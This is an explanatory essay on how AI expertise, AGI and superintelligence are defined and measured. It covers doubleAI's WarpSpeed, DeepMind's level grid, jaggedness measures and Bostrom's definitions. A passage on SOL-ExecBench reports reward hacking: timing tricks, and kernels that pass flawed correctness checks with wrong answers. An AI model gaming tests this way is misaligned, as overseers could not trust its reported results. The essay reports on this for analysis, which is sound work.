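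WarpSpeed's checking combines Input Generation, which looks for inputs that are likely to expose a fault, with Automatic Validation, which uses a description of the problem to check whether an output is correct. Automatic Validation corresponds closely to the paper's example validator. Input Generation departs from the theorem, which needs random inputs of the kind that occur in normal use. Looking for difficult inputs is probably a better way to find bugs, but it gives no estimate of how often the remaining bugs would appear. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to WarpSpeed, although its approach comes from PAC-reasoning.

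In doubleAI's tests, leading general coding agents produced faulty code in about 40% of tasks. According to the announcement, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI often failed even when they had cuGraph's own tests. So many incorrect programs probably pass the library's usual tests, and much of WarpSpeed's advantage could come from having better tests.

WarpSpeed's search method, its training and the amount of computing it used may also matter. The company partly credits a method it calls Diligent Learning, which searches efficiently among ideas when examples are scarce.

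WarpSpeed's accuracy is harder to judge. doubleAI selected the task and wrote the verifiers, and WarpSpeed relied on that kind of verification as it worked. A system that keeps revising its code until a verifier accepts it will get a perfect score from that verifier, even where the verifier is wrong. The speeds are easier to trust because they are measured by a clock, but they matter only if the programs are correct. The 40% figure for general agents also dates from early 2026, and such agents have improved quickly since.

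The comparison with human programmers isn't quite even either. People who maintain a library want code that works on many processors and that their colleagues can understand, while an automated system can tune its kernels to each processor without making them readable. cuGraph's developers might have written faster code with the same freedom, but nobody had done so in ten years, and the reason hardly matters to a user who only wants results sooner.

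### A benchmark from outside the company

In May 2026, doubleAI reported a stronger test, on problems it had not designed. The test used SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's set of 235 kernels from AI models in real use, written for its newer Blackwell processors. *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reports that, after one day of searching, doubleAI's system beat NVIDIA's optimised versions on 90% of the problems, with an average speedup of 2.24 times. A month earlier, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, had published the first major results on the benchmark. Its team of AI agents ran for three weeks and beat the same versions on 63% of the problems, with an average speedup of 1.38 times.

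NVIDIA's versions use PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. Beating optimised PyTorch code is impressive, but a specialist might still write a faster kernel by hand. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", the shortest time physically possible on the hardware. NVIDIA built the benchmark around that limit because beating existing software can be a low bar. doubleAI reported that one of its kernels, for a central operation in language models, came very close to the limit and ran 14.9 times as fast as NVIDIA's version.

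The benchmark's results also depend on how well its checks detect invalid solutions. Programs that search for high scores sometimes find ways to earn them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One trick is to move part of a calculation outside the period being timed. NVIDIA designed its timing to prevent this, but a kernel can also earn a high score with wrong answers that the correctness test fails to catch. doubleAI attributed the largest of Cursor's few wins over WarpSpeed to such tricks. It acknowledged that both systems had optimised their code against the benchmark's tests, so any weakness in those tests could have helped either system.

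This is better evidence than the cuGraph result, because another organisation set the problems and a competitor had already tried them. It is not fully independent, since doubleAI published its own scores and NVIDIA is one of its investors. No outside group appears to have published a replication of the cuGraph speedups, although the rewritten library is on GitHub and anyone with a suitable processor can time it.

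The closest thing to outside confirmation concerns a different product, Maxwell, which doubleAI launched in October 2026. Maxwell rewrites a program's machine code while the program is running. *doubleAI's Maxwell rewrites code as it runs to cut compute costs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that LTX, a company that builds AI models, found its models ran twice as fast with Maxwell. This early customer's result is useful evidence that doubleAI can speed up other people's software, but it is not a controlled test and is not evidence about WarpSpeed's accuracy.

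### From tests to proofs

With Maxwell, the company also changed how it checks its work. No person reviews code that changes while it runs, so an occasional mistake that testing missed could do real damage. doubleAI states that Maxwell formally proves each change harmless before making it. Some of the faster versions work only under certain conditions, and if those conditions no longer hold, a safeguard returns control to the original code. Globes' *Amnon Shashua's doubleAI unveils code execution model* (2026) describes the verifier as a component separate from any language model and a core feature of the company's work.

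This is what the 2024 paper calls logical reasoning, in which every step is certain. The paper proposed scientific reasoning instead, on the grounds that logic is useful only in narrow domains. doubleAI has found a valuable narrow domain and returned to logic, which gives a stronger guarantee than any number of samples.

The company takes the same approach to mathematics. Its Double Agent system searches for new constructions, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirms the results. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап бросил вызов гигантам ИИ-индустрии в решении математических задач* (2026) describes an advance on how long the shortest loop can be, as a network grows, when every point has the same number of links. Double Agent raised a constant in the best known answer from 4/3, where it had stood since 1988, to 8/5, for about $2,000. A human scientist set the direction of the search.

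Globes' *As AI cos make math breakthroughs not everyone is cheering* (2026) gives the same constants but reports that doubleAI had solved the "longest path problem". This seems to be a mistake, since the result is about shortest loops. The result is also an improvement, not a final solution, because the theoretical maximum for the constant is 2.

Globes reports that the specialist system's price was several thousand times lower than what OpenAI spent on comparable problems. But according to the same article, OpenAI's general model needed only about as much computing for an average solution as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so the low price does not show that specialists are cheaper than general models.

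### Where the expertise lies

WarpSpeed runs partly on Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's general models, so AEI in practice looks like a general model inside a specialised system. This weakens WarpSpeed as evidence that generality is unnecessary, since some of its ideas come from a model trained on text about law, poetry and cooking. The 2024 paper also anticipated using such models, noting that they were already good at writing the slow, simple programs that its top-down method needs.

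"Expert" could describe the model, the checking or the two together. The checking seems to matter, since general agents often wrote faulty kernels when they had only cuGraph's own tests, and doubleAI presents better verification as one of the main reasons for WarpSpeed's results. But the company also credits its search method, Diligent Learning, so good verifiers alone may not be enough for a general agent to match WarpSpeed. It therefore seems most natural to call the whole system the expert, just as people judge an astronomer's expertise by work done with a telescope.

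But an astronomer knows when the telescope is faulty, and can often design a better one. Chollet's argument about chess applies here. If doubleAI's engineers have to work out how to check answers in each new field, part of the expertise is theirs, and by the paper's own standard WarpSpeed would have skill without much intelligence. The expertise would belong to the system if it could build its own verifiers for an unfamiliar field. The company claims that its method lets AI develop reliable checks even for problems the AI cannot yet solve. SOL-ExecBench could not test this, because it also consists of GPU kernels.

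Recent results in mathematics also suggest that checking is important. In Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026), Shashua credits Claude with "extraordinary out-of-the-box thinking" for its proof about the limits of algebraic computation, and calls the recent run of results by general models an "AlphaGo Zero moment" for mathematics, even though his company presents AEI as an alternative to AGI. The Hebrew version of the interview, Gilead's *אנחנו עומדים בפני בינת־על* (2026), adds his view that the same thing has not yet happened in software, physics and chemistry because those fields lack absolute verification. If he is right, general models need a reliable way to check their answers to become experts, and they can remain general while using it.

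Two experiments would help separate the language model's contribution from that of the search and the verifiers. doubleAI could replace Claude Opus with a weaker model and change nothing else. If WarpSpeed stayed nearly as good, most of the expertise would lie in the search and the verifiers. Someone could also give a newer general agent the same verifiers and amount of computing as WarpSpeed. If the performance gap disappeared, "artificial expert" would be a good name for a well-equipped general model, and there would be little reason to treat it as a separate kind of AI.

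The company's own use of the term has shifted from method to results. The 2024 paper required a system to reason carefully, learn during use and admit when it did not know something. The WarpSpeed announcement defines AEI as systems that "reliably surpass human experts" where expertise is rarest, slowest to develop and most valuable. A system could meet this newer definition without learning during use. AlphaZero comes close, but board games are not where experts are most needed. The required level of performance has also risen, from matching top experts to exceeding them. AEI therefore starts to overlap with domain-specific superintelligence, which is AI far better than any human in one field and unusable outside it. Shashua's official biography, Mobileye's *Amnon Shashua*, gives doubleAI's mission as cracking "the code of superintelligence".

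WarpSpeed has a high level and very little breadth by the measures in the introduction. Making kernels faster is closer to one family of related tasks than to a whole profession, so WarpSpeed fits the usual definition of narrow AI at least as well as the idea of an expert. The announcement suggests that the same approach could work in drug discovery, chip design and cybersecurity. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026) cites people familiar with Shashua's plans who say that progress had been slower than planned by August 2026. Drug discovery would be the hardest test of the three, because no verifier can quickly establish whether a molecule is safe and effective in patients.

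## Google DeepMind's grid of AI levels

The label "narrow AI" describes WarpSpeed's range but not how well it performs. In November 2023 Morris and colleagues posted a grid that records both, with two columns for breadth (narrow and general) and six rows for performance. The table below gives the thresholds and some placements from the 2024 version.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
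| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
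| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

"Expert" is a modest standard in this grid. In a profession of 100,000 people, up to 10,000 could be better than an Expert system, and up to 1,000 better than a Virtuoso one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want AEI to reason as precisely as the top people in a field, which is closer to Virtuoso and places it in the upper rows of the grid. Ban's AXI doesn't correspond to any particular row because it sets no standard of performance.

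### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and the last cell

The narrow column already has systems in its top row, Superhuman. Morris and colleagues place Google DeepMind's AlphaFold there because it does one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. The row also includes AlphaZero and Stockfish, a free chess engine.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is one row lower. That may be because it lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so it had not beaten every human every time. But the 2017 version, which taught itself the game and beat the 2016 version 100 games to none, is in the same row. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman in its domain. Two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also worked on the grid, so even people who know the scale well can put the same program in different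 rows.

Morris and colleagues reserve "ASI" for the Superhuman row of the general column, so none of these systems is a superintelligence, however far it is ahead of people. Improving AlphaFold at its current task would not bring it any closer to ASI, since it is already in the top row and would have to move to the general column.

Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might have skills that people lack altogether, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. They reason that a system with such a skill outperforms all humans by definition. That is true, but the skill alone is little evidence of superintelligence. Burnell and colleagues note that some AI systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and few people would call them superintelligent for that reason.

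### Where an AI scientist would go

The chemistry system from the introduction matches the best living chemist, so it reaches the 99th percentile but does not outperform everyone. That makes it Virtuoso Narrow AI. A weaker version, better than 90% of chemists, would be Expert Narrow AI.

AXI is easier to place in a row of the grid than in a column. The grid's narrow systems do clearly scoped tasks, but much research is not clearly scoped. A chemist has to choose a question, learn a new technique when the old one fails and recognise when to ask a colleague for help. Morris and colleagues count the last two as metacognitive skills and recommend testing them in any benchmark for AGI. An artificial chemist with both skills would have at least part of what distinguishes general systems from narrow ones, though only within chemistry.

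Real AI scientists are also likely to run on general language models. Suppose one reaches the 90th percentile in chemistry but is only slightly better than an unskilled person at most other things. It is Expert Narrow AI if judged on chemistry alone, but Emerging AGI, the same cell as the 2023 chatbots, if judged on everything. Both labels are correct, but neither describes this combination of abilities. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* has a separate category for it. The lowest stage of that category includes MedPrompt, a way of prompting a general model to answer medical questions, and Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini.

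### "AI as an Expert" is a role

Morris and colleagues also use the word "expert" in their separate scale for autonomy, where it describes how people and AI divide the work. The right-hand column below gives the capability they thought would probably make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Nothing |
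| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates routine parts | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller parts | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works by itself | Virtuoso AGI or ASI |

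A system with an Expert score in one field is likely to serve as a consultant or collaborator. Morris and colleagues thought a Virtuoso narrow system might be enough for the role of "AI as an Expert", but that the role would more likely require Expert AGI. Narrow systems generally need a higher score than general ones for the same role. General systems have uneven abilities, so an Emerging AGI may be Competent or even Expert at the particular task.

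DeepMind's example of the Expert role is scientific discovery with AI, such as protein folding. This is a strange choice, because a biologist gives AlphaFold a sequence and gets a structure back. The biologist is leading, and AlphaFold looks more like a very good tool. It has one of the highest performance ratings in the grid but very little autonomy, which is a good reason to keep the two scales separate.

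AI has also become autonomous earlier than the table suggests. Morris and colleagues thought that fully autonomous agents would probably need Virtuoso AGI. Genewein and colleagues, who still place human-level AGI in the future, describe how AI in 2026 autonomously found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The uneven abilities mentioned earlier could explain this, since software is among the things current models do best.

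### Who counts as a skilled adult

From Level 2 upwards, a system's row depends on who counts as skilled. A chess program that beats 90% of people who know the rules is Expert if all those people count as skilled, but it may be below Competent if only club players do.

Morris and colleagues apply their own rule loosely. The threshold for Expert is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but they give that rating to DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people are not skilled at drawing. Compared with working illustrators, DALL-E 2 might not have reached the 50th percentile, since it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and filled signs with nonsense lettering.

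Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI without mentioning that the two use different comparison groups. Their AGI matches the median human, whereas Competent AGI is defined by the median *skilled* adult. A system could therefore be AGI by the 2026 definition and Emerging by the 2023 one.

The top row is hard to test for a different reason. Nobody can compare a system with every human, and a sample of a few thousand adults is unlikely to include the best person alive at any skill. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AGI to beat the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. They use the 99th percentile instead and advise further checks before drawing conclusions from it. It is easiest to establish that a system is better than every human where people already compete to find the best,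 as in chess and Go, and harder for skills such as managing a hospital or comforting a friend, which have no world champion.

### One system, three levels

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on one, the 92nd on eight, and the 30th on the last. Its level depends on the method used to combine the scores.

| Rule | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|
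| Average percentile | (99 + 8 × 92 + 30) / 10 = 86.5 | Competent |
| Lowest percentile | 30 | Emerging |
| At least 90% of tasks must reach the level | 9 of 10 tasks are at the 90th percentile or above | Expert |

The rules also differ in how changes affect the result. If the system falls from the 30th percentile to the 5th on its weakest task, the average drops by only 2.5 points, and both the average and the share of tasks give the same level as before. If the benchmark's designers instead split the weak task into three, each at the 30th percentile, the system passes 9 of 12 tasks, or 75%. Under the third rule it then falls from Expert to Emerging, although its abilities have not changed. Whether a system passes enough tasks to count as general therefore depends partly on how finely the designers divide them.

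In 2023 Morris and colleagues mentioned the 90% rule as an example but did not adopt it. They suggested a more practical test, in which people keep adding tasks and look for ones most people can do but the system cannot. Once the remaining failures are rare and specialised enough, they no longer matter in practice. By 2026 Morris had moved closer to the second rule. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, base a system's level of AGI on the floor of its abilities. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes the worst result in each family, and requires every one to pass.

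The lowest score matters most when a single failure can do great harm, as when someone must decide whether a system may handle explosives unsupervised. The highest score matters more when one success is enough, as the personal essay *On Jaggedness* argues with the example of a correct proof or a new drug. Most of what people want from an AI scientist is like this. A laboratory can throw away ninety-nine bad ideas for a catalyst and keep the good one, so rating the system by its lowest score would badly understate its value to chemistry.

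### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues use the average score across ten domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with sixteen broad abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. Each domain is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

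| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained. Scores in three domains did not change, and two of those domains concern long-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses this table, even though the figures describe a model from 2025.

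Equal weights are easy to understand but hard to justify. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed gets nine points for it even if it can't retain any new information. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the wider point that the theory fixes the domains, and Hendrycks and colleagues can't revise it to suit a result, but they chose the weights, how to adapt human tests and how to add up the scores.

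A total of 100 requires full marks in every domain, so the average, the lowest score and the share of domains passed are then all at their maximum. Below 100, these measures can differ widely, as they do for GPT-5.

The score's ceiling limits its use for expert AI and superintelligence more than its weights do. Each domain is worth at most ten points, so a system that proves new theorems gets the same mark for mathematics as GPT-5 did. The score measures distance from a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues intended, but unlike the upper rows of DeepMind's grid, it cannot distinguish a competent generalist from an ASI.

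### Measuring a jagged profile

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the 2023 field experiment with management consultants that popularized the word "jagged". AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model that is good on average can therefore be hard to use, because the user can't tell which tasks it will help with. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this pattern to training. Models improve fastest where there is plenty of data and a clear way to score answers, and they lag where human behaviour doesn't reveal the thinking behind it.

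Morris, Altman and colleagues propose a measure of this unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the system's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. The result, *z*, is how many standard deviations the system scores above or below the human average. They limit *z* to between −3 and 3 to reduce the effect of any one extreme result. The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the *z* values across tasks, so it is zero when *z* is the same on every task.

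They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual puzzles (*z*) | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two scores. The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because its weaker skill improved more. If *z* follows a normal distribution, the floor rose from about the 15th percentile to about the 68th. On the grid, the older model would be Emerging and the newer one Competent, if two tasks were enough and the people who did the puzzles counted as skilled adults.

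The mathematics and puzzle scores, however, come from different kinds of people. The mathematics scores come from contestants who had to qualify for AIME, whom Morris, Altman and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a more ordinary group. An average adult would probably get almost nothing right on AIME. Compared with such adults, both models would reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and *J* would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. Morris, Altman and colleagues offer their figures only as an illustration, but the difference is large enough to matter to anyone publishing the index for real models.

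*J* is also a poor measure of specialization. If a system scores 3 on one task and −3 on all the others, its *J* is 1.8 with ten tasks but about 0.6 with a hundred, which is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's figure. *J* falls because the system scores the same on almost every task, so the one exception has little effect. The highest possible value, 3, goes to a system that scores 3 on half the tasks and −3 on the rest. Identifying a system that is expert only in chemistry would therefore require the whole profile of scores, which Morris, Altman and colleagues recommend publishing alongside *J*.

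They expect the shape of the profile to affect people's jobs. A very jagged system leaves gaps for people to fill, so it may make workers more valuable. A smoother one might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than a person, and then replace people quickly. They also suggest that a specialist system that can't carry out plans across several fields is arguably less likely to escape human control. They call for studies to test these hypotheses.

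### The chatbots of 2023 and the claims of 2026

The only AI examples in the general column, which include ChatGPT and Bard, are now out of date. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* repeated in 2025 that no system had got past Emerging AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

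Under the grid's definitions, Emerging AGI already existed by 2023, so an announcement that AGI has arrived is new information only if it refers to a higher level. The consultancy Forrester titled its comment *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, though it may not have been using "competent" in the grid's sense, which is the 50th percentile of skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues think current models are not yet general enough for Competent AGI.

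Astra's results also show how much a rating can depend on the software around a model. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal itself. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. Morris and colleagues had seen a similar gap with DALL-E 2, which they rated Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write good prompts for it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the people in the comparison group the same tools.

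## Definitions of superintelligence from Good and Bostrom to 2026

In Morris and colleagues' grid, an ASI is any general system that outperforms every individual human, even if only slightly. Definitions of superintelligence predate the grid by decades, and most require a much larger margin.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the first influential definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough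 to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at "all" of those activities, so a single exception disqualifies it. His argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that the machine be better at designing machines. It could be hopeless at poetry and still start the explosion, which is why some forecasters treat an automated AI researcher as a separate milestone.

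The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual name, and his definitions allow for exceptions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. His best-known definition, in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), is an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The book's third chapter gives another definition, which Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture at Gresham College.

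| Bostrom's wording | Better than whom | At what |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field |
| 2014, main definition | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest |
| 2014, third chapter | The best current human minds | Many very general cognitive domains |

The main definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. If it means typical adults, a system could qualify without matching any leading chemist or lawyer. The third chapter again makes the best minds the comparison, but it requires superiority in only "many" domains rather than "virtually all", so a system could be superb in twenty broad fields and useless in twenty others. Wilks notes that Bostrom admits the definition is vague, and explains that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

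Other writers did not require a wide margin over human intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including one from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) complains that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

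### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, because four and a half hours would give it about five years of uninterrupted thinking. At a million times human speed, it would do about nine centuries of thinking in an eight-hour day, which Bostrom rounds up to a millennium.

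A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. It is best at work whose parts can be done and checked separately. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It could do intellectual work that people can't do at all, just as people can do things that other animals can't.

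*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. It suggests that the collective form may be a means of becoming faster or better rather than a separate kind of improvement. Bostrom thinks the three forms are good at different tasks but that each could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. This assumes the minds are clever enough to begin with, since a mouse that thought a million times faster would still not invent a computer.

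The collective form also changed Bostrom's reason for excluding companies. In 1998 he argued that companies and the scientific community are not intellects, and that they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his 2014 book, he accepts that a group can be superintelligent but sets the bar above every existing group. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, therefore calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

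Researchers disagree about how much a collective gains from extra members. One participant in the reading group counted significant advances in science and technology and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. On this view, the way science is organised limits progress, and adding scientists achieves almost nothing. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first graphene experiments were simple and worth a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment needed a stack of perfectly clean layers that was extremely hard to make.

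The count of advances fits either explanation. If bad organisation is to blame, a well-organised collective of AI systems could be enormously more productive than science is today, but better organisation would help much less if the remaining problems are simply harder.

### Superintelligence in one field

Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which is far above human level in only one field. *AI as IA* (2025) gives as examples Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which is slightly less narrow because it plays Go, chess and shogi. *AI as IA* reserves superintelligence "strictly understood" for general systems.

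"Super" therefore describes a level of performance, not breadth, unless the writer adds "general" or implies it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) use chess to show how much breadth matters. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had done significant work on it.

The chemistry system from the introduction matches the best living chemist, but it would have to be far better to qualify as a domain-specific superintelligence. If it outperformed the whole chemistry profession, it would meet a much higher standard than Bostrom's but be no closer to ASI, because it would still know only chemistry.

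A newer use of "domain-specific superintelligence" largely drops the requirement for superhuman performance. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses the phrase for an architecture in which a small language model splits a request into parts and sends each part to a specialised model. For a question about a disrupted supply chain, one of these models forecasts storms from meteorological data. The design is meant to save energy, time and money, and it does not require the weather model to be better than a good forecaster. The complete system can also answer questions in many fields, so it is not domain-specific in Bostrom's sense. In 2026, the phrase can therefore refer either to a system's ability or to the way its parts fit together.

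### Tens of thousands of experts and the tools of 2010

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, gives the most concrete threshold for general superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues require an AGI only to match the median human, but an ASI to be superhuman at virtually everything people do or care about. They compare an ASI with a large group of people because it may consist of millions of copies of one model working in parallel, which makes it hard to tell an individual from a group.

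The group's tens of thousands of experts have ten years to work on a single problem, but only with the technology, textbooks and other knowledge available in 2010. An ASI has to do reliably better than the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

With 30,000 experts, the human effort is

30,000 experts × 10 years = 300,000 expert-years

This equals 7,500 careers of 40 years each. Since "tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 to 90,000, the total could be between 200,000 and 900,000 expert-years. For comparison, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped build the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, over about ten years. Even if all 10,000 had worked full time throughout, that would be only 100,000 expert-years.

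The ASI has one year, or 8,760 hours. If an expert works 2,000 hours a year, the group puts in 600 million hours. To match that in a year, a single mind of expert quality would have to think roughly 68,000 times as fast as a person, without breaks. Bostrom's simulated brain, at a million times human speed, would need 25 days.

The calculation wrongly treats expert-years as interchangeable. Thirty thousand people can try thousands of approaches at once, but if each step of a problem takes a year and depends on the previous one, they can complete only ten steps in ten years. A single very fast mind could complete many more, although it would lack the group's variety of training and opinion. This is probably why the threshold gives a group size and a duration instead of a total.

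Real groups of that size also waste a great deal of effort, which would make them easier for an ASI to beat. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the ASI with the best result the group could hypothetically achieve, using whichever team size works best. If one brilliant member would do better alone, they compare the ASI with that person's work.

The tenfold speed requirement is harder to justify for every task. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years of use means following patients for ten years, however intelligent the researcher is. Genewein and colleagues include the pace of physical experiments among the fundamental limits on an ASI. Either the requirement covers only the thinking, or such tasks are among the exceptions that "virtually all" allows.

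### Why 2010?

The date fixes the standard, which would otherwise keep rising as better tools make people more capable. Without the date, in the extreme case, a group could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer, so no system could ever count as superhuman.

Genewein and colleagues say that ten years with 2010 technology is too little time for this trick. History supports them. People who started with the tools of 2010 had GPT-3 by 2020 but nothing close to an ASI, even though they were free to invent new tools.

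Because the date is fixed, the imaginary group falls further behind real scientists every year. Biologists in 2026 can look up a protein's predicted shape in seconds, while the 2010 group would have to work it out in a laboratory. By 2040 a system might beat the group comfortably, and so count as an ASI under this definition, yet still be less capable than an ordinary research team using the software of the day.

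Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that doesn't involve dates. A system would count as ASI once it did virtually as well alone as it did working with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and expect it to be a harder standard to meet, perhaps much harder, because people might still have something to add long after AI systems had overtaken them.

In chess, people could still improve on a machine's play years after the best machine had beaten the best person. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs working with ordinary computers won an open tournament in which grandmasters could use computers too. Today a human partner adds little or nothing to a top engine in ordinary play.

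They rejected the definition because it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile. This is an objection to the name more than to the test. The test doesn't require a group size, duration or year, whereas nobody will ever run one that requires assembling 30,000 experts and taking away every tool made since 2010. For a particular task, someone could run this test by comparing the AI's results with and without human help.

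### The Legg-Hutter measure

Both definitions still depend on human performance. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, wanted a measure that did not. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, and Legg and Hutter thought this unsuitable for machines, whose abilities might differ by many orders of magnitude and would keep changing. Their measure is

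Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A chess opponent or a maze could be one.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
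- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game in which two coins are tossed and the agent earns a point for correctly guessing the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one is right half the time, while an agent that always guesses two is right a quarter of the time, so the first has twice the expected reward.

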